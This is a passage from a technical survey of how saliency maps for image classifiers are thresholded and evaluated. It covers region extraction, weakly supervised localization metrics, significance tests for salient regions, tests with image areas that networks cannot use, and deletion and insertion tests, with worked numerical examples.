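Under the 15% rule, doubling the peak cuts the region in half, although the three cells that drop out have not changed. Setting the threshold relative to a percentile avoids this. For example, 20% of the second-highest value, 0.62, gives a threshold of 0.124, which keeps six cells whatever the peak is.

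The fixed-share rules don't depend on the peak, but they also don't adjust to the size of the object. If an object fills 60% of the image, a region with 15% of the pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.25 with it. Fixed shares also produce some agreement by chance. *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* uses the IoU of two median regions, each covering half the image, to check whether two networks focus on the same parts of an X-ray. Two randomly chosen halves share a quarter of the pixels on average and together cover three quarters, so their expected IoU is about 0.33.

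*Entropy-Gradient Grounding* (2026), which finds evidence in images for vision-language models, instead sets the threshold at the bend in the sorted values. It draws a straight line from the highest value to the lowest and picks the value farthest from this line. This elbow method keeps four of the ten values given above, or three if the peak doubles. It has no percentage to adjust, but its threshold still depends on the peak.

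No single threshold suits every image. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for CNNs on SAR images* (2025) thresholded the same saliency map of a radar image at several levels. At 45% of the map's maximum, the resulting box fitted the object well. At 30%, it included a lot of background, and above 45% it covered only part of the object. The best level differed between images. In *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, the best threshold setting ranged from 71 to 96, depending on how much of the scan the tumor covered.

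Every rule in the table except the median also selects a region in any map that isn't completely uniform, even if the map contains only noise. A selected region is therefore not evidence that the classifier found anything there.

### What falls below the threshold

A threshold considers each pixel on its own, but many dim pixels can add up to more than a few bright ones. Suppose a CAM map has the value 1 on an object that fills 5% of the cells and 0.1 everywhere else. The 20% rule marks exactly the object. The class score, however, is the average of the map, which is

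0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

The background contributes 0.095 of the score, or about two thirds, although the region makes it look as if the network does not use the background.

Turning a saliency map into regions of interest discards the total saliency over the background, which is needed to judge whether a network relies on shortcut cues there. In *Towards Scalable Insect Monitoring*, Gardiner, Rowlands and Simmons (2024) trained small networks to detect insects in camera-trap pictures and concluded from saliency maps that the networks relied little on misleading background features. Supporting a conclusion like this requires the background's total saliency as well as its brightness compared with the insect.

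### Connected patches, boxes and masks

The pixels above the threshold often form several separate patches, called connected components. Zhou and colleagues kept the component with the largest area and drew the smallest box that contained it, and Selvaraju and colleagues did the same.

The largest component is not always the most important one. Arrange the ten values from the previous example in a row:

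0.16, 0.22, 0.35, 0.18, 0.04, 0, 0.08, 0.62, 1.00, 0.12

The 15% rule leaves two components, one with the first four cells and one with the cells 0.62 and 1.00. The first has more cells, so the box leaves out the two brightest cells in the map. With the mean as the threshold, only the 0.35 cell remains on the left, and the box moves to the right end of the row. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* avoids this by ranking components by the sum of their values, which under the 15% rule is 0.91 for the left component and 1.62 for the right one. The method also smooths the map before thresholding to remove small isolated peaks, and it can keep several components.

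Jiang and colleagues drew one box from the smallest to the largest coordinates of the selected pixels, without looking for components, so one stray pixel in a corner can stretch the box across the image. Korsch and colleagues wanted several boxes, one for each part of a bird or car. They grouped the remaining pixels by position, saliency and color, starting from the highest peaks, and chose each box to leave out as few of its group's pixels as possible.

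The choice of boxes can affect a published score as much as a change of method. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues first took one box from the map of each of the five most likely classes, which gave an error of 42.9% on the test set. They then used a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third, which lowered the error to 37.1% with the same network and maps. They chose this selection because it had improved results on the validation set.

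A box also contains pixels that the threshold excluded, while a mask keeps the region's shape. For a thin diagonal object such as a snake, most of a perfectly placed box is background. Box IoU and mask IoU are therefore different measures, even for the same map.

### Separating the map from the threshold

Weakly supervised object localization is the task of finding objects with a network that learned only from class labels. Between 2016 and 2019, the reported share of images given both the right class and a correct box rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for the best later method on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. On ImageNet, it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

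Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that much of this improvement came from thresholds and other settings rather than better maps. The best threshold depends on the data and the network, and each method had its own way of choosing it. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), their extended version of the study, lists these choices. Some papers followed CAM's 20% rule, one searched over a range of thresholds, and one did not discuss the threshold. For CutMix, a training method that pastes parts of images into each other, the paper describes a threshold of 0.15 after max normalization, but the code applies 0.15 after min-max normalization.

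With a fixed threshold, a method can also score higher because of a change in its maps that is unrelated to accuracy. Hide-and-Seek, which hides random patches of the training images, produces maps with brightness spread over more of the object, so the same threshold gives a larger box than it does for CAM. A lower threshold would also have enlarged CAM's box.

Choe and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that do not depend on any one threshold. For images with annotated masks, they vary the threshold τ over its whole range and compute

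precision(τ) = pixels kept on the object / all pixels kept

recall(τ) = pixels kept on the object / all pixels of the object

Each time a lower threshold raises recall, one multiplies the increase by the precision at that point. The sum of these products is the pixel average precision (PxAP). Suppose the object in the ten-value example covers the cells with 1.00, 0.35 and 0.22. Going down from the top, each of these cells adds a third to recall, and the precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/4 at the three points. The average precision is therefore

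1/3 × (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) = 0.81

Doubling the peak would not change this, because the cells would stay in the same order. In practice, the calculation pools pixels from many images, so normalization still has some influence.

For images with annotated boxes, Choe and colleagues count how often the box at threshold τ has an IoU of at least δ with the annotated one, and report the best result over all thresholds:

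MaxBoxAcc(δ) = max over τ of BoxAcc(τ, δ)

MaxBoxAcc uses δ = 0.5. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and considers the boxes around all components instead of only the largest. Both versions use the map for the correct class, whether or not the network predicted it, so classification errors don't affect the localization score.

They then tested CAM and five later methods on three networks and three datasets, with the same number of annotated images for adjusting each method's settings. The table gives percentages averaged over the networks, with MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB and PxAP for OpenImages:

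| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot at the center of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six methods for each network | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the annotated images | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The best of the later methods beat CAM by 0.2 points, averaged over all datasets and networks. The method in the first row uses no classifier, yet it finds more than half of the objects on ImageNet because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. CAM improves on that result by 11 points.

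The last row gives the results for a network that Choe and colleagues trained to mark objects directly, using the same annotated images that served to adjust the other methods (10 per class on ImageNet and 5 on the other two datasets). It beat all of those methods. They conclude that anyone with such annotations should probably train on them instead of using them to choose settings.

### Later results with these measures

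Kim and colleagues used MaxBoxAccV2 and PxAP to compare the normalization formulas. Their averages for CAM over three networks were:

| Normalization | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Max | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| PaS | 63.6 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| IVR | 64.2 | 64.3 | 60.6 |

No normalization formula is best on all three datasets, but each alternative to min-max, which Choe and colleagues used, beats it on at least one. Changing the formula partly changes their ranking of methods. On CUB, Hide-and-Seek scored slightly below CAM with min-max (60.6 against 61.1) but clearly above it with IVR (67.9 against 64.3). At least one method later than CAM therefore had better maps than their comparison suggested, although IVR needs annotated images to choose its percentile.

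*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) points out that the best-threshold measure, MaxBoxAcc, counts an IoU of 49.9% and an IoU of 1% equally as failures when δ is 0.5. One method reached a MaxBoxAcc of 98.45% on CUB, which makes the dataset look solved, but the method's average IoU was only 73.12%. The paper recommends reporting average IoU alongside MaxBoxAcc.

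MaxBoxAcc also uses annotated boxes to choose its threshold. If these boxes come from the test images, the result is an upper bound, as it is when Winsor-CAM chooses the best percentile for each image, although MaxBoxAcc uses one threshold for the whole dataset. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that this violates the principle of weak supervision and reports results on a separate set of images. Yasuki and Taki mark the published CUB scores of three methods because the thresholds for those scores did not come from a separate set.

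Their comparison suggests that the network now matters more than the localization method. Plain CAM reached a MaxBoxAcc of 73.2% on CUB with a ResNet and 90.99% with RepLKNet. They attribute the difference mainly to feature maps that respond to the whole bird, and found that effective receptive field size explained it less well. *Region-CAM* (2025) confirms that localization results still depend on the threshold. Its method outperformed three others at every threshold tested, which is stronger evidence than a lead at a single threshold.

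### What a tuned threshold measures

An annotated box shows where the object is, so the threshold that best reproduces such boxes is the one at which the map best matches the object's location, regardless of which parts of the image the classifier used.

Choe and colleagues illustrate the conflict with ducks. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and few visible feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch with feet. Suppose an accurate map gives the head 0.9, the water 0.6 and the feet 0.3. The duck consists of the head and the feet, but no threshold can keep both and exclude the water:

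| Threshold | Region |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Head |
| 0.5 | Head and water |
| 0.2 | Head, water and feet |

Choe and colleagues prove that, even if a map gives the exact probability of the class for every patch, a threshold can separate object from background only if every feature of the object is at least as strong evidence for the class as every background feature. To meet this condition, they suggest adding training images of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks. These images would make water weaker evidence of a duck, so they would change the classifier as well as the map.

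If water fills most of the picture, the two lower thresholds give a box around nearly the whole image. Tuning on annotated boxes will then usually select 0.7, the only threshold in the table that excludes the water. The resulting region looks more sensible than the saliency map, but it omits the evidence for a shortcut cue.

Tuning the threshold can also make a region too large. All CUB images contain birds, so a classifier only has to tell species apart. Choe and colleagues suspect that this is why their networks focused on parts of the bird. The annotated box surrounds the whole bird, so a threshold low enough to fill it will include feathers that may hardly have affected the score.

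One can instead judge a threshold by its effect on the classifier. *Fusion-CAM* varied the threshold that removes weak values from its maps and recorded the average drop in class probability. On ImageNet, the drop was 13.7% without a threshold, 13.3% at a threshold of 10%, and 15.7% at 50%. Across six datasets, thresholds of 10% to 30% gave the smallest drops, but the differences were mostly small. This test needs no boxes and would not penalize a region for including the water. However, average drop favors regions that cover more of the image, so it gives little reason to prefer a tight outline.

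### Testing a region for significance

The pixels in a medical scan's region of interest may really differ from the rest of the image, or the procedure that selected the region may have picked out random noise. An ordinary significance test of the difference is misleading, because the same image supplied both the region and the data for the test.

The bias appears even if ten pixels contain only random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the saliency map marks the three brightest. On average, these three exceed the other seven by about 1.5. An ordinary test assumes the two groups were chosen in advance, so it would place a difference that large about 2.2 standard deviations from zero and give a p-value of about 0.03. The test would typically report a significant region in pure noise.

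Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, describe a corrected test. They treat each pixel value as an unknown true signal plus normally distributed noise of known variance. The salient region contains the pixels where the saliency map exceeds a fixed threshold. The null hypothesis is

average true signal inside the region = average true signal outside the region

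The correction, selective inference, compares the observed difference only with differences from images that would have produced the same region. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Let z be the difference between the average pixel value inside the region and the average outside. Vary z by adding one constant to all pixels inside and another to all pixels outside, and leave everything else in the image unchanged.
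2. Find all values of z for which the classifier and the saliency method still produce exactly the same region.
3. Calculate how often noise alone would give a difference at least as large as the observed one, counting only these values of z.

Suppose z has a standard deviation of 1 under the null hypothesis, and the observed difference is 2.2. The ordinary p-value is 0.028. If this region appears only when z is at least 1.8, the corrected p-value is the probability of exceeding 2.2 divided by the probability of exceeding 1.8:

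0.0139 / 0.0359 = 0.39

A difference of 2.2 is unremarkable among images that would have led to this region in the first place.

The second step can be done without running the network for every one of the infinitely many values of z. The network is piecewise linear, so each value in a CAM map is a piecewise linear function of z, and one can calculate the exact intervals in which the region stays the same. Shiraishi and colleagues reduce the work further by calculating upper and lower bounds for the p-value during the search. If the upper bound falls below the significance level, the region is significant and the search can stop.

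*Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) describes an earlier version, which compares the region with the same area in a reference image, such as a healthy person's scan, instead of with the rest of the same image. In one scan without a tumor, the CAM region had an ordinary p-value of 0.00 and a corrected p-value of 0.43. In a scan with a tumor, both were 0.00.

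Miwa and colleagues also generated 1,000 pairs of noise-only images for each of several image sizes. The ordinary test produced too many false positives, while the corrected test kept them at the intended 5%. A Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter for every region the method might have selected, also controlled false positives but detected the fewest real differences. An image with n pixels has 2ⁿ possible regions, so this correction is extremely strict even for tiny images. Shiraishi and colleagues compared the inside of a region with the outside, and they also found that the ordinary test failed and the corrected test worked.

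These guarantees require a correct noise model and a threshold fixed in advance. If a user tries several thresholds and keeps the region that looks best, the correction does not cover that extra selection.

The test also compares pixel values, and its null hypothesis doesn't involve the class score. A bright label in the corner of an X-ray can differ significantly from the rest of the image even if removing it would leave the score unchanged. A region whose texture determines the classifier's answer can have the same average brightness as its surroundings, so the test would have no difference to detect.

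## Tests with image areas the classifier cannot use

Researchers can test whether a saliency map highlights pixels that have no effect on the class score by cutting every connection between one area of the image and the output. Any importance the map places on that area is an error, whatever the rest of the network does. Such errors are hard to check for in an ordinary network because nobody knows exactly which parts of an image it uses.

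Rao and colleagues point out that covering the area with gray pixels would not give the same certainty, because the patch's shape and position could still influence the classifier.

### Four photographs with separate outputs

In the Grid Pointing Game, all four photographs can affect every class score, so a map that highlights two similar dogs in opposite corners may be correct. Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull, short for "fully disconnected". They pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately, so that no receptive field crosses a border, and give each photograph its own copy of the classification layers. Each copy's scores therefore depend only on its own photograph.

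The photographs at the top left and bottom right show the same class. A method that marks whatever is typical of the class will mark both, although only one affects the score being explained. Rao and colleagues built 1,000 such grids from ImageNet photographs and computed maps for these two corners, which gave 2,000 maps per method. As in the Grid Pointing Game, they measured the share of each map's positive values that lies in the photograph that affects the score.

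Final-layer Grad-CAM highlighted both corners. For a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the formulas show why. Let each photograph have Z cells, and let w_k be the weight that connects channel k to the class. For the top left score, the derivatives are

G_k(i, j) = w_k / Z in the top left photograph, and 0 in the other three

Grad-CAM averages them over all 4Z cells of the grid, which gives

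α_k = w_k / (4Z)

The bottom right score gives the same weights, so Grad-CAM produces the same map for both corners. The two corners' shares of the map's brightness cannot add up to more than 1, so Grad-CAM cannot average more than 0.5 on this test with such a network, however good its feature maps are. VGG-19 has several fully connected layers, so its two maps can differ, but the brightness in each was still concentrated in both corners. Ablation-CAM and the other methods with one weight per channel had the same problem.

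The plain derivative, activation times gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Layer-CAM were nearly perfect because they use each cell's own derivative. That derivative is zero in the three disconnected photographs, and multiplying it by an activation leaves it at zero. The few errors at deeper layers came from enlarging the map. In the last layer of ResNet-152, for example, neighboring cells are 32 pixels apart, so interpolation can spread brightness up to 16 pixels across a border.

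Among the methods that hide parts of the input, occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected photograph does not change the classifier's output, although a square that straddles a border also gives some credit to the wrong side. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and weights each mask by the resulting class confidence, did poorly at every depth. Its masks leave many areas visible at once, so a disconnected area gets credit whenever it shares a mask with a useful one. These errors did not average out over 1,000 masks, and the maps were noisy for about half of the grids.

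The methods ranked in much the same order at intermediate layers. After the ninth convolution of VGG-19 and the second stage of ResNet-152, activation times gradient and integrated gradients kept almost all their positive values in the correct photograph. Grad-CAM did worse there than at the last layer. Rao and colleagues found the same trends at every convolutional layer of VGG-11, at every block of ResNet-18, and in a small VGG network trained on CIFAR-10.

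DiFull also helps explain why activation times gradient gave noisy maps at early layers in the Grid Pointing Game. On DiFull, activation times gradient assigns no importance where no connection exists, so the noise must come from the network's actual derivatives. Blurring had reduced this noise, but it slightly lowered the DiFull scores because it spread brightness across the borders.

DiFull is artificial because ordinary networks process the whole image together. Rao and colleagues therefore added a second test, DiPart, in which the convolutional layers process the entire grid and only the classification layers are separate. Both tests were already in the 2022 version of the study. In DiPart, cells near a border can respond to the neighboring photograph, so some brightness there may be correct. The results were very similar to DiFull's. For the derivative-based methods, localization got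 somewhat worse in layers closer to the input, but the only brightness outside the right photograph was in a narrow strip around it.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Rao and colleagues rearranged networks that others had trained on whole images, but in 2024 Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that never had access to part of the image. They started from VGG-16 and removed the last pooling layer, so that the first fully connected layer receives feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. They fixed all of that layer's weights for the lowest nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows can affect the class scores.

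Cells in these five rows have large receptive fields, so only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, lie outside all of them. The network classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the center. The network is therefore a realistic classifier, but it is only one network of one type.

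They prepared two sets of 100 images, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal:

- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to a 54-row strip from another photograph of the same class.
- STACK-GEN consists of generated pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cropped them so that one of the two animals lies mostly in the blind area.

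For each image, they computed maps for the class that the network predicted and measured how much of each map lay in the blind area:

μ = (length of the map's values in the blind area) / (length of all its values)

Length here means the square root of the sum of squares. A perfect map scores 0. A uniform map scores √(54/224), or 0.49, rather than 0.24, because of the square root. The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100:

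| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map (calculated) | 49.1 | 49.1 |

A map would get Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 if the blind area were uniformly about 41% as bright as the rest. The score is not the percentage of the map's brightness that lies in the blind area. At 41%, the blind area would be much dimmer than in a uniform map but still above Grad-CAM's usual threshold of 15% of the maximum, so the region of interest would include an animal that the network cannot use. The scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

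Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, as expected, because it ignores the layers after the activations, and the restriction applies only in those layers. XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ weight the derivatives differently from Grad-CAM but still give each channel a single weight. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights whose map gives the highest class score when used to mask the image. Making the map brighter in the blind area cannot lower that score, so the search does not discourage it.

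HiResCAM scored exactly zero on both sets. Layer-CAM was not tested in this experiment, but it would also score zero because, like HiResCAM, it multiplies each activation by its own derivative.

Both sets of images make the error easy to trigger because the second animal activates the same channels as the first, and Grad-CAM gives those channels high weights. If the bottom of a photograph showed only grass or floor, the map would probably be less bright there. The scores are therefore better evidence that the error can occur in a trained network than of how large it is in everyday use.

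### The theorem about an untrained network

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight unused areas in a much simpler, untrained network. The network takes a grayscale image and has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and a single linear layer that produces the class score. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled grid are zero. All remaining weights and all filter values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ.

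Let the feature maps have Z cells before pooling and P cells after it, and let m be the patch of pixels that the filters cover at cell (i, j). If V is greater than 20, the theorem gives a lower bound for the average Grad-CAM value over all random choices of the weights:

average Grad-CAM(i, j) ≥ (V − 20)/√V × √(P/(16π)) × (τ²/Z) × ‖m‖

Here ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch. The bound is positive for every patch that is not completely black, including patches in the lower half.

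The proof has four main steps:

1. Grad-CAM's weight α_k is the sum of the linear layer's weights for channel k, divided by Z. Only the upper half contributes to this sum, and α_k is a random number with mean 0.
2. For fixed filters, the sum Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j) is also normally distributed with mean 0. Its standard deviation grows with the activations at the cell.
3. The final ReLU sets the negative half of this distribution to zero, which raises the mean from 0 to about 0.4 standard deviations.
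4. Averaging over the random filters gives the bound.

The number 20 comes from a general inequality used in the last step (Chebyshev's). The exact average is positive even with fewer filters.

The third step also limits what the theorem shows, because any random quantity with mean zero would have a positive average after a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the average is zero in both halves of the image, and a given cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The theorem thus proves that Grad-CAM does not keep the unused half dark, but not that it systematically favors that half.

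The bound is the same in both halves of the image. If identical patches appear in the upper and lower halves, they produce identical activations, and Grad-CAM multiplies these by the same weights. The two patches therefore have equal values on the map, although only the upper one can affect the score. This argument does not depend on the weights being random, so it also explains why both animals are bright on the trained network's map.

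To connect the theorem to trained networks, Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that in certain regimes networks stay close to their initial state during training. They also note that networks have usually ended in a single linear layer since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each channel before that layer, so every cell in a channel gets the same weight. The theorem requires weights that differ between the two halves, so it does not apply to a ResNet's last layer. Their experiment with the trained VGG network is stronger evidence than the theorem that the problem matters in practice.

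### Dark areas that the network can use

HiResCAM gets a perfect score, but its map also stays dark over an area that the network can use. In the masked VGG network, the enlarged map is always dark from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the class score. Pixel rows 89 to 170 can affect the score, but the map can never highlight an object there at its actual position.

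The size and spacing of the receptive fields explain the gap. Cells in the last layer are 16 pixels apart, so the fifth row, the lowest usable one, is centered near pixel 72. Its receptive field is 196 pixels wide and reaches 98 pixels further down, to about pixel 170, just above the blind area. The sixth row is centered near pixel 88 and has the value zero, so interpolation fades the map to black there.

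If an animal's paw at pixel row 140 activates a cell in the fifth row of the map, the enlarged map shows the bright area around pixel row 72, far above the paw. Any method that enlarges a coarse map can misplace evidence like this, but the error stands out in this network because the mask cuts off all the cells that would normally cover the lower part of the picture.

The practical size of the error is uncertain because Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not measure how strongly the score depends on the rows between pixels 89 and 170. Luo and colleagues found that pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence, so the rows just above pixel 170 may hardly matter. Rows closer to pixel 89 probably matter more.

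An intermediate-layer map would reduce the error. Tracing the connections back from the fifth row of the last layer shows which cells of each earlier block can still affect the score. The first row of the table matches what Taimeskhanov and colleagues report, and the others follow from the same architecture:

| HiResCAM computed at | Rows of cells that can affect the score | Map always dark from pixel row | Share of the image |
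|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 | 5 of 14 | 89 | 61% |
| Block 4 | 16 of 28 | 133 | 41% |
| Block 3 | 38 of 56 | 155 | 31% |
| Block 2 | 82 of 112 | 166 | 26% |
| Block 1 | 168 of 224 | 169 | 25% |
| Pixels | 170 of 224 | 171 | 24% |

Moving the split back by one block removes more than half of the excess. The map's derivatives then pass through three more convolutions and become noisier. The move would not help Grad-CAM, because it uses one weight per channel and would still highlight cells in the blind area at every block.

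### Why passing is not enough

Highlighting a disconnected area is a definite mistake, but a method that avoids it may still be wrong about everything else. Rao and colleagues therefore describe DiFull as a coarse sanity check that is necessary but not sufficient for a good method, since it cannot test how a map distributes importance within the right photograph.

A map can score almost perfectly in DiFull without showing which part of the connected photograph mattered. For example, the plain derivative's map at the last layer of a ResNet is uniform over that photograph and zero elsewhere.

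Derivative-based methods pass these tests by construction. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains why for prediction functions in general. If a function does not depend on an input, its derivative with respect to that input is zero everywhere, and so is the input's share under integrated gradients. Both methods can also give zero to an input that the function does depend on. The derivative does this for the second activation in the earlier example, a + min(d, 3), when d is above 3. Integrated gradients does it when positive and negative derivatives along the path cancel.

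Three simple scores illustrate this. Each depends on an activation a, and d is a second activation with the value 4. The table gives the importance of d under three methods, with zero as the baseline:

| Score | Does it depend on d? | Activation times gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a + min(d, 3) | Yes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a + d − 2 × ReLU(d − 2) | Yes | −4 | 0 | 0 |

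In the last row, the second activation's contribution rises to 2 as d goes from 0 to 2, then falls back to 0 at d = 4. Cut-off tests cover only the first row, where all three methods are right. Each method also gives zero in one of the other two rows, even though the score depends on d in both. So these tests can detect when a method assigns importance to something the score doesn't depend on, but not when it misses something the score does depend on.

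These tests also cannot show whether a method marks useful features or merely conspicuous ones within the connected area. An edge detector confined to the connected photograph would pass DiFull. This matters because *Feature salience* (2026) reported that watermarked pixels received about twice the importance of the average pixel, largely regardless of whether the watermark helped to predict the class, and that the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

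LRP was nearly perfect on DiFull, but this result depends on how the network is constructed. Rao and colleagues built an equivalent version of VGG-19 in which LRP with the positive-only rule gave almost all relevance to the disconnected photographs. They inserted a layer with two extra units, one that sums all activations from the disconnected photographs and one that computes the negative of that sum. The next layer adds the two, so they cancel and the class scores stay the same.

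Suppose a unit in that next layer receives 5 from the connected photograph, 95 from the first extra unit and −95 from the second, so its input is still 5. The positive-only rule ignores the −95 and divides the relevance between 5 and 95, so 95% of it goes to photographs that have no influence on the score. Under the basic rule, the two extra units receive 19 and −19 times the relevance. These amounts cancel when they reach the same activations, so the disconnected photographs stay dark. Nobody would normally build a network with such units, but the example proves that the positive-only rule does not guarantee that disconnected photographs stay dark. Activation times gradient does guarantee this, because two networks that compute the same function of the activations have the same derivatives.

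HiResCAM scores zero on the masked VGG because the derivatives in the masked rows are zero. The proof by Draelos and Carin does not cover this network, which has three fully connected layers. The score also does not show that HiResCAM divides importance correctly among the five remaining rows.

Both tests also use altered networks, so Grad-CAM's failures may not fully carry over to ordinary ones. At the last layer of an unmodified ResNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree, and neither can highlight a cell that the classification layer does not use. DiFull creates the failure in a ResNet by pooling each photograph separately. These failures are therefore no reason to distrust a final-layer Grad-CAM map of an ordinary ResNet.

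At an intermediate module, the derivatives differ between cells even in an unaltered network, and Grad-CAM averages over these differences just as it averages over the disconnected photographs. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a result consistent with this, though from a test that removes pixels from ordinary images. Grad-CAM did worse there at an intermediate layer than at the penultimate one. For intermediate-layer maps, the cut-off tests therefore favor methods that keep each cell's own derivative, such as HiResCAM, Layer-CAM and integrated gradients, over those that use one weight per channel.

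## Tests that remove regions or randomise the network

Altering a network so that its class score cannot depend on part of the image shows whether a map still highlights that part. But this does not test how the map ranks the areas that the network can use. Removal tests, such as deletion and insertion, test that ranking on the original network. Another kind of test keeps the image unchanged and replaces trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes.

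### Deletion and insertion curves

Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced the usual removal test in 2018, together with RISE. A deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Rank all pixels from brightest to dimmest on the map.
2. Replace the brightest few percent with a fill, such as gray, black or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the classifier and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
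4. Continue with the next brightest pixels until only the fill remains.

One then plots the probability against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. A small area is better because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts with the fill and restores the saliency map's brightest pixels first, so a large area is better.

Suppose an image consists of four equal patches: a duck's head, water, grass and sky. With all four replaced, the probability of "duck" is 0.1. The head adds 0.5, the water adds 0.3, and the grass and sky add nothing. A map highlights the head but gives the water the lowest value of all. These are the probabilities during deletion:

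| Order of removal | None removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map's: head, grass, sky, water | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.425 |
| Random (average) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Best: head, water, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |

The map also beats a random order on insertion, with an area under the curve of 0.575 compared with 0.5 for the random order and 0.725 for the best order. But the map leaves out the water, which supplies three eighths of the evidence. With a real photograph, nobody knows the best order, and comparing the map with a random order would not reveal the omission.

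Deletion and insertion can also disagree, because insertion tests whether the marked pixels are sufficient for the classification and deletion tests whether they are necessary. Suppose a picture contains two strawberries and either one is enough for the classifier. A map that marks only one of them does perfectly on insertion, because restoring that strawberry restores the full probability. The same map does worse on deletion, because removing that strawberry first leaves the probability unchanged.

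### What the fill and the mask's shape add

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with a gray hole is unlike anything in the training data. When the probability falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to the unfamiliar image. Most of an insertion curve has the same problem, since it begins with an image that is nearly all fill.

The shape of the removed region can also carry information about the class. If a map outlines a duck exactly, deletion leaves a duck-shaped gray area, which the classifier may still label as a duck. The probability then stays high and the map scores badly, although every pixel of the duck is gone. On insertion, the same outline can raise the map's score, because the shape of the revealed region suggests a duck regardless of the pixels inside it.

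In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues responded to the first problem with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the same share of pixels from every training and test image, filled the gaps with the average color, and trained a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with these gaps, a lower accuracy should reflect lost information. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still classified about 64% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 77% for intact images. Removing the pixels ranked highest by three input-level maps (the plain derivative, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) lowered accuracy no more than random removal did.

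However, retraining changes what the test measures. For example, a faithful map of Li and colleagues' boat classifier highlights the water. A network retrained on images with the water removed can learn to use the hull instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map scores poorly on ROAR. ROAR therefore measures whether the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacks, whether or not the original network used that information. The new network can also learn to recognize classes by the shapes of the removed regions.

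ROAD ("remove and debias"), which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills in removed pixels so that they blend into their surroundings and reveal less of the mask's outline. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise. Where the neighbors are missing too, it solves for all missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. Rong and colleagues found that methods then ranked much the same with and without retraining, so they dropped the retraining, which reduced computation by up to 99%.

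### Searching for pixels that preserve the output

One can also search for a sufficient region directly instead of testing a finished map. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, do this with a method called SEAMS. It gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1 and builds a composite image. Where the mask is 1, the composite shows the original pixel. Elsewhere it shows a mixture of a heavily blurred copy and a strongly distorted copy of the same image. The method then adjusts the mask to minimize

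average of (output for the composite − output for the original)² + 2α

where α limits the mask's average value. The first term keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the mask small. Each step uses new distortions, so the mask cannot adapt to one particular fill.

For ConvNeXt-Tiny on ten photographs, the resulting masks kept about 1% of the image on average (α ≈ 0.012). With the rest of the image blurred, the probability of the class was still 0.85.

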